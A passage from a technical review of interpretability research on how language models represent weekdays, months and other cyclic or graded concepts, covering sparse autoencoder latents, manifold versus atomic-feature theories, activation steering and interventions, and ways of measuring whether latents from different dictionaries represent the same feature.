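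Neither index measures whether the days are in the right order, although their order is the most surprising part of the result. Seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement would match the calendar one time in 360. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. Chance can't explain the order of the months, even though someone who inspects thousands of plots will see some patterns by accident.

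The Mistral dictionary also placed related words between the classes, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Adding two decoder vectors always gives a point between their directions, so the reconstruction would put "winter" there if the word activated the latents for both months. These positions therefore don't show that the model has a continuous scale of time.

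Another test by Engels and colleagues avoids this problem by using Mistral's activations directly. They fitted a plane to the activations for the seven days and projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto it. The "early" phrases shifted towards the previous day and the "late" phrases towards the next. In ordinary text the days formed separate clusters with little between them, so whether the circle looks discrete or continuous depends partly on the phrases researchers give the model. The test also does not show whether the model represents a point between two days as a time of its own or as a blend of the two, which is the point that *Spokes, not a Ring* disputes.

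### Larger structures in a dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied how whole dictionaries of features from the language model Gemma 2 2B are arranged. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern.

Their search among decoder vectors found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the activations of an early layer for pairs of words with known relations. The main difference between the words in a pair was their length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that vary a lot between groups and little within them. After this projection, the steps for each relation lined up much better.

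This shows that irrelevant variation can hide a regular shape, but the projection was fitted to the same groups it displays. With many dimensions and few examples, this method can make even random groups look separate. Clear parallelograms among word pairs not used to fit the projection would be stronger evidence.

At a larger scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same passages also have similar decoder vectors. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from layer 12, ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents by these records, without using the decoder vectors. With two groups, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

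Decoder vectors predicted these groups far better than chance. The overlap between groups based on joint activity and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its decoder vector scored 74 standard deviations above the same classifier trained on random vectors. These figures rule out a random layout, but they are a poor measure of the relationship's strength, because with thousands of latents even a modest relationship is many standard deviations from chance.

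Being active in the same passage is also a much weaker condition than being active on the same token. A latent for semicolons and one for variable names can belong to the same group even if no token activates both. The training objective itself can also bring decoder vectors closer together, as absorption did with the dog and labrador latents. So the groups describe the dictionary, and perhaps only part of their layout comes from Gemma.

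Li and colleagues found that the variance of the dictionary's decoder vectors along each principal component falls as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 in the early and late layers they report. By this rule, the hundredth component has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first at layer 12, and roughly a third in the other layers. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the variance would be about the same along every component.

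The variance of the activations themselves fell much more slowly. Li and colleagues do not determine the cause, but one possibility is that the analysis counts every decoder vector once, however rarely its latent is active. If the autoencoder splits a few topics into hundreds of narrow latents, those topics will dominate the shape of the dictionary without dominating the activations.

### Latents that tile days, years and character counts

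The circle of weekdays comes from a whole group of latents, so it doesn't show what each latent does. To examine this in Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues wrote template sentences that differed in only one thing, such as the day, a person's age, the temperature or a colour, and applied PCA to the model's activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth shapes with similar values next to each other. Colours, for instance, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension.

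They then plotted the activation of each latent against the value of the concept, as neuroscientists do when they record which stimuli a neuron responds to. Some latents were selective for a single weekday and others for a range of years. The autoencoders divided the concepts unevenly, splitting some parts more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant latents.

Such plots are weak evidence of tiling, because a latent that captures an axis of the plane also has a peak. For example, the Monday latent in the four-latent dictionary is most active on Monday and inactive on four of the other days. A better check is to add latents one at a time and record how much of the variation they explain together. On the weekday circle, four latents on the half-axes explain about 25 per cent each, so the four together complete the reconstruction. With one latent per day, each explains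 14 per cent, so four explain 57 per cent and all seven are needed. If some latents are redundant, the total rises even more slowly.

In 2025, Anthropic reported tiling for another kind of quantity, the number of characters already in a line. The study examined how a language model decides where to break a line, which requires keeping track of this number. The model represents the counts along a curve, and latents tile the curve, each covering one range of counts.

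The bend in the curve makes such latents possible, because a ReLU latent can only be active on one side of a plane. If the counts lay on a straight line, a latent could respond to all counts above or below some value, but never to only a range in the middle. Because the curve keeps bending, a plane can separate a middle range from both ends.

### Groups that decoder cosines miss

The method of Engels and colleagues groups latents by the cosines between their decoder vectors, so it finds a circle more easily when many latents tile it and neighbours have similar vectors. The method can fail when only a few latents capture the circle. Four latents on the half-axes of a plane reconstruct a circle exactly, but the cosines between them are 0 and −1, so no threshold above zero links any of them. With five evenly spaced latents, the cosine between neighbours is 0.31, still below the threshold of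 0.5 used for Mistral.

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by joint activity instead, using the same statistical model as on their synthetic shapes. It is the Ising model from physics, applied to whether each latent is active (s = 1) or not (s = 0):

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active independently of the other latents. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive when latents i and j tend to be active together and negative when they tend not to be. Capture tends to produce positive couplings and tiling negative ones, so a coupling of either sign can indicate a shared manifold.

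In language models, this method recovered manifolds already known from labelled examples, along with new ones. The paper concludes that similarity between decoder vectors is not enough to find manifolds. For example, each half-axis latent is active together with each of its two neighbours on a quarter of the circle, and never with the opposite latent. If few inputs involve the circle, neighbours are active together far more often than unrelated latents, so the couplings can reveal the group even though the cosines between decoder vectors don't.

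Joint activity is harder to interpret when latents are rare. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in a thousand would be active together on only about one token in a million. To tell whether rare latents actually exclude each other, researchers need an enormous amount of text or text selected so that the latents are more common. Engels and colleagues suggest linking latents that have either similar decoder vectors or similar patterns of activity.

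### One circular feature or several simple ones

The weekday circle started a debate about what counts as a feature. In the simplest form of the superposition hypothesis, features have nearly perpendicular directions and overlap only because there are more features than dimensions. Some researchers argue that this hypothesis doesn't account for an ordered circle. In their thought experiment, a model's activations are rebuilt with the same features, active on the same inputs, but with new random directions that are almost perpendicular. A list of features and their activations would describe both versions equally well, yet in the rebuilt version Tuesday would no longer lie between Monday and Wednesday.

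This is a good objection to the view that only the total amount of interference matters. It is weaker against a version of the hypothesis that includes correlations, because small networks trained on correlated months also put them in calendar order. But that version needs the correlations as well as a list of separate features to explain the arrangement.

Engels and colleagues propose to keep superposition and change its units. An activation vector is still a sparse sum, but each term may be an irreducible feature with several dimensions:

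x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

The columns of each matrix Vᵢ span a small subspace, fᵢ is a point in it, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. The number of features that fit can provably still grow exponentially with the size of the space, although the guaranteed number falls as the features gain dimensions. On this view, the days of the week are a single feature, and the angles between individual days are part of what that feature represents.

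Bhalla and colleagues treat activations as sums of points on manifolds. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. They argue that manifolds are probably the right unit for interpretability, but they don't claim that real networks follow this model exactly. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is a sparse sum of one-dimensional "atoms", with at most K active at a time. By their main uniqueness theorem, if every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary describes the data exactly with as few latents and as few active at once. A smaller exact dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active latents.

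They used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, to show that circles are compatible with this view. They gave it the 366 dates of a leap year as strings such as "March 5", selected twelve month-related latents from a dictionary of 131,072, and applied PCA to the latents' activations, ignoring their decoder vectors. The manifold of dates appeared again. A similar test with eight latents recovered a manifold of colours. They conclude that correlated activity among one-dimensional features is enough to produce such shapes.

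Latents with separate directions can produce a circle if neighbouring months activate some of the same latents. Suppose that each date activates its own month's latent at 1 and the two neighbouring months' latents at 0.5, and that all twelve latents have perpendicular directions. The first two principal components then show the months in calendar order around a circle, although they account for only half of the variation. Without this overlap, the months would all be equally far apart, with no circular order, and any two components would account for only 18 per cent of the variation.

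The experiment doesn't show where that overlap comes from. The encoder calculates every activation from the embedding, although Peng and colleagues say that ignoring the decoder vectors separates correlated activity from correlated directions. If the model already places January next to February, a latent that responds to the January direction will also respond a little to February, and the activations will show the same circle as the embedding.

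The theorem also fits weekdays poorly. It requires every combination of K atoms to occur, but no token names both Monday and Thursday. The theory also doesn't allow the decoder vectors of up to 2K atoms to cancel, or nearly cancel, in a weighted sum. Any three vectors in a plane can cancel this way, so seven weekday atoms could not lie in one plane. If at least four atoms can be active at a time, the seven would need seven independent directions, so the circle would be only the most visible part of their arrangement.

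If the weekdays are one circular feature, nearly all the variation between them, apart from differences in strength, should lie in the plane of the circle. If they are seven atoms with overlapping activity, much of the variation should lie outside that plane. A plot of two components can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the variation outside those components would help.

Peng and colleagues also suggest why existing dictionaries contain clusters of similar decoder vectors. In Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Each of these latents may mix an atom for the place itself with a shared atom for the area. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally strong, any two such latents have a cosine of 0.5. A dictionary with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, should represent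 the shared atom separately.

They found some evidence for this among latents for words that begin with "a" followed by particular letters. The median cosine between the decoder vectors was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.01 in one of 131,072, which also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once. But a single shared atom makes all the members of a group equally similar, so it would explain why the weekdays form a cluster but not why Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Friday. Neighbouring days would be closer only if they shared further atoms, such as one for the weekend. Repeating the comparison with weekday latents would therefore be a better test of the dispute.

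The theory's other main support is that dictionaries of different sizes contain similar decoder vectors. About 70 per cent of the decoder vectors in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues, however, expect dictionaries to vary between runs because many tilings describe the same manifold equally well. For a circle, both can be true. If two sets of seven evenly spaced latents are rotated against each other, each latent still has a cosine of at least 0.90 with the nearest latent in the other set, so different tilings would count as the same features at a threshold of 0.7.

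### Prompts, projections and plots

Much of the visible geometry depends on the inputs that researchers choose. When only the day changes in a template sentence, nearly all the variation comes from the day, so PCA will show the weekdays even if they account for a tiny part of the activations in ordinary text. Peng and colleagues started with 765 distinct colours and kept 374 bright and saturated ones. Removing the greys and dark shades makes a circle of hues easier to see. They also chose the latents by inspection, so their examples show that a few latents can reproduce the shape, but not that a typical group would.

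PCA can also produce curves from simple data. If a model represents temperatures so that nearby values are similar and distant ones are unrelated, the first two components behave roughly like cos u and cos 2u, where u increases steadily with temperature. Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. For values that repeat in a cycle, the same calculation gives a circle. These shapes are real properties of the activations, but they follow from local similarity alone and are equally consistent with a manifold, a multi-dimensional feature and a set of overlapping atoms.

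Whether a circle appears also depends on the layer. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts that name a day of the week and ask which day comes a certain number of days later. They found the circle of starting days in many layers of both models, but not all. A model can also have a circle without using it for this kind of calculation. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 such weekday questions correctly, when guessing among the seven days would give 7 on average.

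## Interventions: whether models use the circular arrangement

A projection that shows seven days in a circle describes the activations, but later layers may get the day from directions that aren't in the plot. To test whether a model uses the circle, researchers change the activation vector while the model is running and look at the output. If moving the vector from Monday's position to Friday's, with everything else the same, makes the model answer as though the text had said "Friday", then later layers must be getting the day from the plane containing the circle.

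### Replacing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues gave language models weekday questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Pairing each starting day with one to seven days to add gave 49 prompts, and a similar task with months gave 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models had only trivial accuracy when the sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

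The intervention changes the activation vector at the token that names the starting day. At a given layer, the researchers took these vectors from all the prompts and kept their five largest principal components. They then fitted a linear map P, the "circular probe", which sends the five components to a point on a circle. The target for day number a is c(a) = (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). To change the day to a′, they replaced the vector with

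x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(a′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average vector over all prompts, W contains the five principal directions, and P⁺ (the pseudoinverse of P) turns a point in the plane back into five components. The new vector has the new day's position on the circle and average values in all other directions. The averaging removes any traces of the old day that could interfere with the new one. The number of days to add comes earlier in the prompt, so it is still available to the model.

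The researchers moved every prompt to every other starting day or month, for a total of 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. They recorded the logit (the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) of the original answer minus that of the new answer. A negative difference means the model now gives the new answer a higher score than the original. For comparison, they also replaced the whole vector with one from a prompt that named the new day, replaced only the five principal components, and replaced the whole vector with the average.

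In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector. The effect drops off at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing the five components, even though these contain the circle, because replacing them leaves the rest of the vector unchanged and the old day may still be represented there. The experiment shows that the circle's plane contains enough information for later layers to identify the day. The model may also store the day elsewhere, and testing this would require erasing only the plane and checking whether the model could still answer.

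The same method works with a plane from a sparse autoencoder. Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe within the plane of the weekday group in their dictionary for layer 8 of Mistral 7B.

| Source of the probe | Average logit difference at layer 8 | The same probe at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Plane from the dictionary | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.01 means that the new answer is about 7.5 times as probable as the old one, taking the geometric mean over prompts. The dictionary's plane is a little less effective at its own layer but still works two layers earlier, where the other probe has no effect. This is the best evidence that a group of latents can identify a subspace that the model uses. It provides little evidence about the individual latents, since other groups of decoder vectors could span the same plane.

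Engels and colleagues also placed the vector at positions on and off the circle, from the centre out to twice the radius, and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle, and they conclude that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. The result would be the same if the model took the vector's dot product with each of seven separate directions in the plane and chose the largest, because this would divide the plane into seven wedges. The top answers alone therefore don't show whether the model uses the angle or chooses among seven directions.

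### Where the addition happens

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by first adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 to February in later layers. Small networks trained on modular addition instead do something like rotating around a circle, where adding three days would mean three sevenths of a full turn.

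To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues trained small subspaces whose contents could be swapped between prompts. If a subspace at the final token holds the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". This worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be swapped instead. So layer 18 combines the inputs. They then looked for a circle of days or months there, using the circular probes from the earlier work. They found one at the token that names the day or month, but at the final token no probe reliably detected one before layers 22 to 25.

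They also swapped activations between the calendar tasks and ordinary addition. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month prompt tended to produce "February", and such transfers succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a circle with twelve positions would put them at the same point, yet they gave different numbers after the swap.

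The sums do have circular components, but with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues steered the answers to the calendar tasks by changing these components, using probes trained only on addition. But they had to enlarge the components tenfold, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

These results narrow the earlier conclusion but don't contradict it. Moving the starting day within its plane changes the answer because later layers read the day from that plane. At least in this model, the addition then happens at another token and in another format. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral and an earlier Llama with different prompts, so their models may have calculated differently, but their intervention would have worked either way.

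### Steering between neighbouring values

A model may use seven positions on a circle even if the positions between them represent nothing. One way to test this is steering, which means moving the activation gradually from one class towards another and watching the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days, temperatures, ages, years and colours. They averaged the activations for successive values of each concept, then moved in small straight steps from one average to the next. At each step, they added the displacement to the activation of a fixed prompt and recorded the probabilities of a few chosen words. For temperature, these words ran from "freezing" to "burning". For weekdays, they were the names of the seven days, measured after the question "What day is it?"

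The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the manifolds influence the model's behaviour. For weekdays, though, the gradual change is weak evidence that the model represents them as a continuum. A model's output probabilities are continuous functions of its activations, so a path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" must pass through intermediate probabilities, even if no point on it represents a time between the two days.

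In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line between the same endpoints. They averaged the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

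The orderly transitions are partly built into the method. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should output those days along the way as long as each average produces its own day. If the seven averages were all at right angles to each other, a curve through them in any other order would produce transitions in that order. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a similar curve through the output distributions. This correlation is also partly built in, because if neighbours are equally far apart on each curve, it is 1 whatever order the curves follow.

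The unaltered outputs give better evidence for the calendar order. When the output is uncertain, most of the probability not assigned to the correct day falls on the days next to it. Working backwards, a search for activations that would move the output along its own curve found a path that bent like the activation curve.

The jumps on the straight path are easier to explain if the days differ outside the plane of the heptagon as well as within it. If the model read the days by dot products in that plane alone, an equal mixture of Monday and Thursday would score highest for the days in between, Tuesday and Wednesday. One would expect such differences near the output, where each day needs its own token.

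### Seven states with little between them

In October 2026, *Spokes, not a Ring* tested directly whether the positions between weekdays mean anything. Its main model is also Llama 3.1 8B, and it constructs the curve in the same way. For each day, the researchers averaged the activations from templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then fitted a periodic cubic spline through the seven averages in calendar order, a smooth closed curve σ(u) that passes exactly through each average. To steer a prompt about day s, they replaced its activation a with

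x = a + σ(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the average for day s. At u = s/7, numbering the days from 0, nothing changes, and intermediate values of u move the activation between days.

The important difference is the layer at which they intervened. They changed the weekday token's activation at layer 2, before nearly all of the model's computation, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps along the curve then had unequal effects, with the output changing little near a day and quickly between days, in a staircase pattern. At layer 28, the same kind of steering changed the output much more smoothly. The staircase pattern also appeared with the arithmetic prompts from the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, so different prompts don't explain the disagreement. A small shift in the activation near the output leads almost directly to a small shift in the scores, whereas an early shift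 passes through many layers that can suppress or amplify it.

To measure this more precisely, the researchers computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each number at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the combined sensitivity to changes in all directions. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary inputs often lie in regions of low sensitivity, so a minimum suggests a state the model normally occupies. The map of the weekday plane had seven minima, one at each day. They extended inwards and outwards from the curve, so the paper calls them spokes.

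How much more sensitive the models were between the days than at them depends on the direction of the change:

| Model | All directions together | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 times | 3.71 times |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 times | 6.68 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 times | 1.34 times |

The evidence is strong for Mistral and Llama along the curve, and weak for GPT-2 XL. The difference in Llama is only 12 per cent in the overall norm, because the norm combines thousands of directions that may have nothing to do with weekdays.

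The pattern may arise because the model's vocabulary contains seven separate weekday names, whose scores change abruptly. Together, these names had only about 2 per cent of the next-token probability at the end of the template sentences, but their logits changed a lot. When the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) and recalculated the output distribution, the changes were substantially smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens also showed the pattern. The weekday names therefore account for a good part of the effect in the outputs, but not all of it. The paper gives no single percentage for their share.

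Further evidence against a continuous ring comes from a search for something that the positions between days could represent. Time of day is the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* finds the same movement with 22 clock times on each of the seven days, but the shift is at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

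An intervention then tested whether the small shift mattered. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the part of the early-to-late direction that does not follow the curve moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random change did almost nothing. The model represents the time, but not as a position between days on the circle. I find no comparable weakness in this test, because it used the same prompts and the same size of change in both directions, and the change had a clear effect off the curve and almost none along it.

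Uncertainty about the day is another candidate. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", a balanced choice between days reduced the activation's radius by 21 to 27 per cent but left its angle almost unchanged, close to that of one day. For neighbouring days, however, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly. The researchers also examined about 33,000 excerpts from web text that end with a day of the week. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift left seven clusters. Because the excerpts end with the day's name, they don't test the effect of a time of day that follows it, as in "Monday night".

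The paper states several limits. The high sensitivity between the days could partly result from the spline, since a different curve would pass through different points. Nobody fully understands what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark the states that a model normally occupies. Weekdays take only seven values, so they may be unusually likely to look discrete, and the paper leaves continuous concepts such as colour to future work. It doesn't treat the circular order itself as an illusion.

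### Latents that match a feature but stay silent

A sparse autoencoder latent's decoder vector may match a feature's direction even though the encoder never activates the latent for that feature. Bal tested this in a bottleneck model with eight dimensions and 32 features of unequal importance. The model represented 22 of the features well. He trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on its middle layer and matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. He counted a feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

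Bal then ran two interventions. In the ablation test, he set a feature's matched latent to zero when only that feature was present. In the steering test, he switched the latent on when the feature was absent. In each test, he divided the change in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs, which served as the control. A ratio near 1 means that the latent has no specific effect on its feature.

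| Autoencoder | Recovered features | Recovered, but latent never active |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

These figures come from a repeat of the experiment with stricter control of numerical differences. The 77 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from the original run with k = 13. It represents 17 of all 22 matches, including poor ones, and the text mentions only one of the 17 as passing the 0.90 threshold. Before the repeat, an average of only about 11 per cent of features had passed it at this setting. The rise to 18 of 22 in the repeat is much larger than the earlier variation between seeds, so the results for k = 13 need an independent check.

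Most of the silent latents can be explained by Bal's matching method, which ignored the sign of the cosine. Features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, so the same latent was the closest match for both. It was active whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Removing it had no effect on feature 8, but subtracting its decoder vector raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as the others, so the direction affects the network's output even when the latent is inactive. Feature 8 may also have had its own latent with a slightly lower absolute cosine, which the method would have missed because it keeps only the closest match.

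The same mistake is possible with weekdays. On the flat heptagon, Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so in a dictionary without a Monday latent, this method could match Monday to the Thursday latent. Keeping the cosine's sign and checking that the latent is active on Mondays would prevent this.

Bal also used 83 concepts to test an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 small, defining each concept by eight sentences about it and eight others. He estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the averages for the two sets of sentences and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them was never active. With so few cases, the true share of such latents that are never active could be from below 1 per cent to about 58 per cent.

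### Order, continuity and use

The experiments support three separate claims to different degrees: that the classes have a circular order, that the model represents a continuous circular variable, and that the model uses the subspace.

| Claim about weekdays | Experiments that bear on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The days lie in calendar order around a circle | Projections, circular probes, and the unaltered outputs in Wurgaft and colleagues | Strong in several models |
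| Positions between the days have a meaning of their own | Early steering, clock times and uncertainty in *Spokes, not a Ring* | Mostly against |
| Later layers read the day from the plane | Replacement of the circular component by Engels and colleagues | Strong for early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |

Smooth steering near the output doesn't settle whether the representation is continuous. A model can also read a plane without calculating in it, as Llama 3.1 8B does in decimal addition. In the same model, the direction that changed the predicted hour lay almost entirely outside the weekday plane, so the model can use the time of day without relying on a circle of days.

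None of the weekday experiments switched individual latents on or off. If a dictionary has one latent per day, adding Tuesday's latent at full strength to a Monday vector gives a vector that points halfway between the two days but is 1.8 times as long as either day's. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents often works poorly because it leaves the manifold in this way. Replacing Monday with Tuesday would also require removing the Monday latent. Whether this swap has the same effect as moving the day within its plane remains to be tested.

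## Measuring whether two latents represent the same thing

Suppose two autoencoders, trained on the same layer from different seeds, each have a latent labelled "Monday". The two latents may have decoder vectors that point the same way, they may be active on the same tokens, and removing either one may change the model's output in the same way. A pair can be similar in one of these ways but not the others. The apparent agreement between the two autoencoders therefore depends on which similarity researchers measure and how they pair up the latents.

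### Three kinds of similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines all three similarities in the same form. Latents j and k come from two different dictionaries. Each has a decoder vector d of length 1 and an activation h that depends on the input, and E is the average over inputs.

- Decoder similarity: dⱼ·dₖ
- Activation similarity: E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])
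- Causal similarity: E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²), where eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

In the last formula, a is the activation vector and F is what the model then computes from it, such as the logits. So eⱼ is the change in the output from removing latent j's contribution. Each formula is a cosine between two directions, two lists of activations or two lists of output changes.

Decoder similarity needs only the weights. Activation similarity also needs a collection of text, and the result can depend on which text is used. Causal similarity takes the most compute, because the later layers have to run again for every latent removed.

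Activation similarity lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike correlation, is calculated without subtracting each latent's average activation. Two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all tokens, always with the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. If each is active on one token in a thousand, the similarity is 0.001. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that two rare latents are related, but it may mean nothing for very common ones.

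### Same direction, different inputs

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect.

In the first case, the network represents one feature along a direction g, with a strength z that varies. One latent has activation z when z is at most 2, and the other has activation z when z is above 2. Each is otherwise inactive. Both have the decoder vector g, so together they reconstruct zg exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active on the same input.

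In the second example, the features are fur and whiskers, which always occur together with equal strength. Their directions are at right angles, and each feature has its own latent. The two latents have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

The proof allows any activation pattern, but an ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce the first example, because a latent that grows with z cannot switch off when z passes 2. Such an encoder can still produce the same result if the network also represents some context at right angles to the feature. Suppose m is 1 on Mondays and c is 1 in formal letters, and both are 0 otherwise. A latent computing ReLU(m − c) is active only on Mondays outside formal letters, and one computing ReLU(m + c − 1) is active only on Mondays inside them. If both latents write along the Monday direction, they have a decoder similarity of 1 but are never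 active on the same input.

Causal similarity depends on both of the others, and on the later layers. If those layers were linear, with a matrix J, it would be

activation similarity × cosine of the angle between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ

Its size could then never exceed the activation similarity. The second factor can differ greatly from the decoder similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two decoder vectors that share a large part and differ only in the sign of a small part. If the small part is a tenth as long as the shared part, the vectors have a cosine of 0.98. But if the shared part has no effect on the later layers, removing one latent moves the output in exactly the opposite direction from removing the other. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when each latent's contribution is small.

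### Removing a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. For each sampled latent, Li removed its contribution from all patches, separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another run, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original latent.

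Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of latents. In the setting with the fewest passes, 512 of the 2,560 pairs were strong matches, with cosines above 0.7 for both the decoder and encoder vectors, but 208 of these failed. Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every decoder vector but shuffled the encoders among the latents. None of the 640 pairs tested passed, even though each had a decoder similarity of exactly 1.

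The same comparison is possible without running the later layers, by looking only at what the two latents add to the activation vector. The error is then

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder similarity, ρ the activation similarity, and r the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Suppose that the two latents have identical activation patterns, so ρ = 1, and that their decoder similarity is 0.7. Even with the most favourable r, the error is 0.51, twice what Li allows. No pair with a decoder similarity below 0.87 can stay within the limit, so the common threshold of 0.7 accepts latents whose contributions differ a good deal.

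This error predicted the result of the full test well. Its predictions were wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines. Li added the error measure after seeing the first results, but its advantage reappeared on new images and for a second sample of latents. The measure misses some cases. For example, one pair added similar vectors at the layer, with an error of 0.18, but had an error of 0.45 at the output, and this happened again on images that weren't used to select the pair.

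### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers must decide which latents to compare between two dictionaries. The simplest way is to match each latent in one dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as found again if the cosine between the two decoder vectors is at least 0.7. This method takes little compute and gives a result for each latent, but it can match several latents to the same neighbour.

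Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use one-to-one matching instead. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing that uses every latent exactly once and has the highest total similarity. They run it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and call a latent shared only if both runs pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cosines formed separate high and low groups, which partly justifies a threshold between them.

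Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can give different results when a latent has split. Suppose dictionary A has latents for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday with orthogonal decoder vectors, and dictionary B has three latents for Monday in different contexts, all with the same decoder vector as A's Monday latent. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A finds a perfect match for all three latents, but from A to B it finds one only for Monday. One-to-one matching also finds only one perfect match, and it pairs the other two Monday latents with Tuesday and Wednesday. Neither method shows that B's three latents together cover the same inputs as A's Monday latent.

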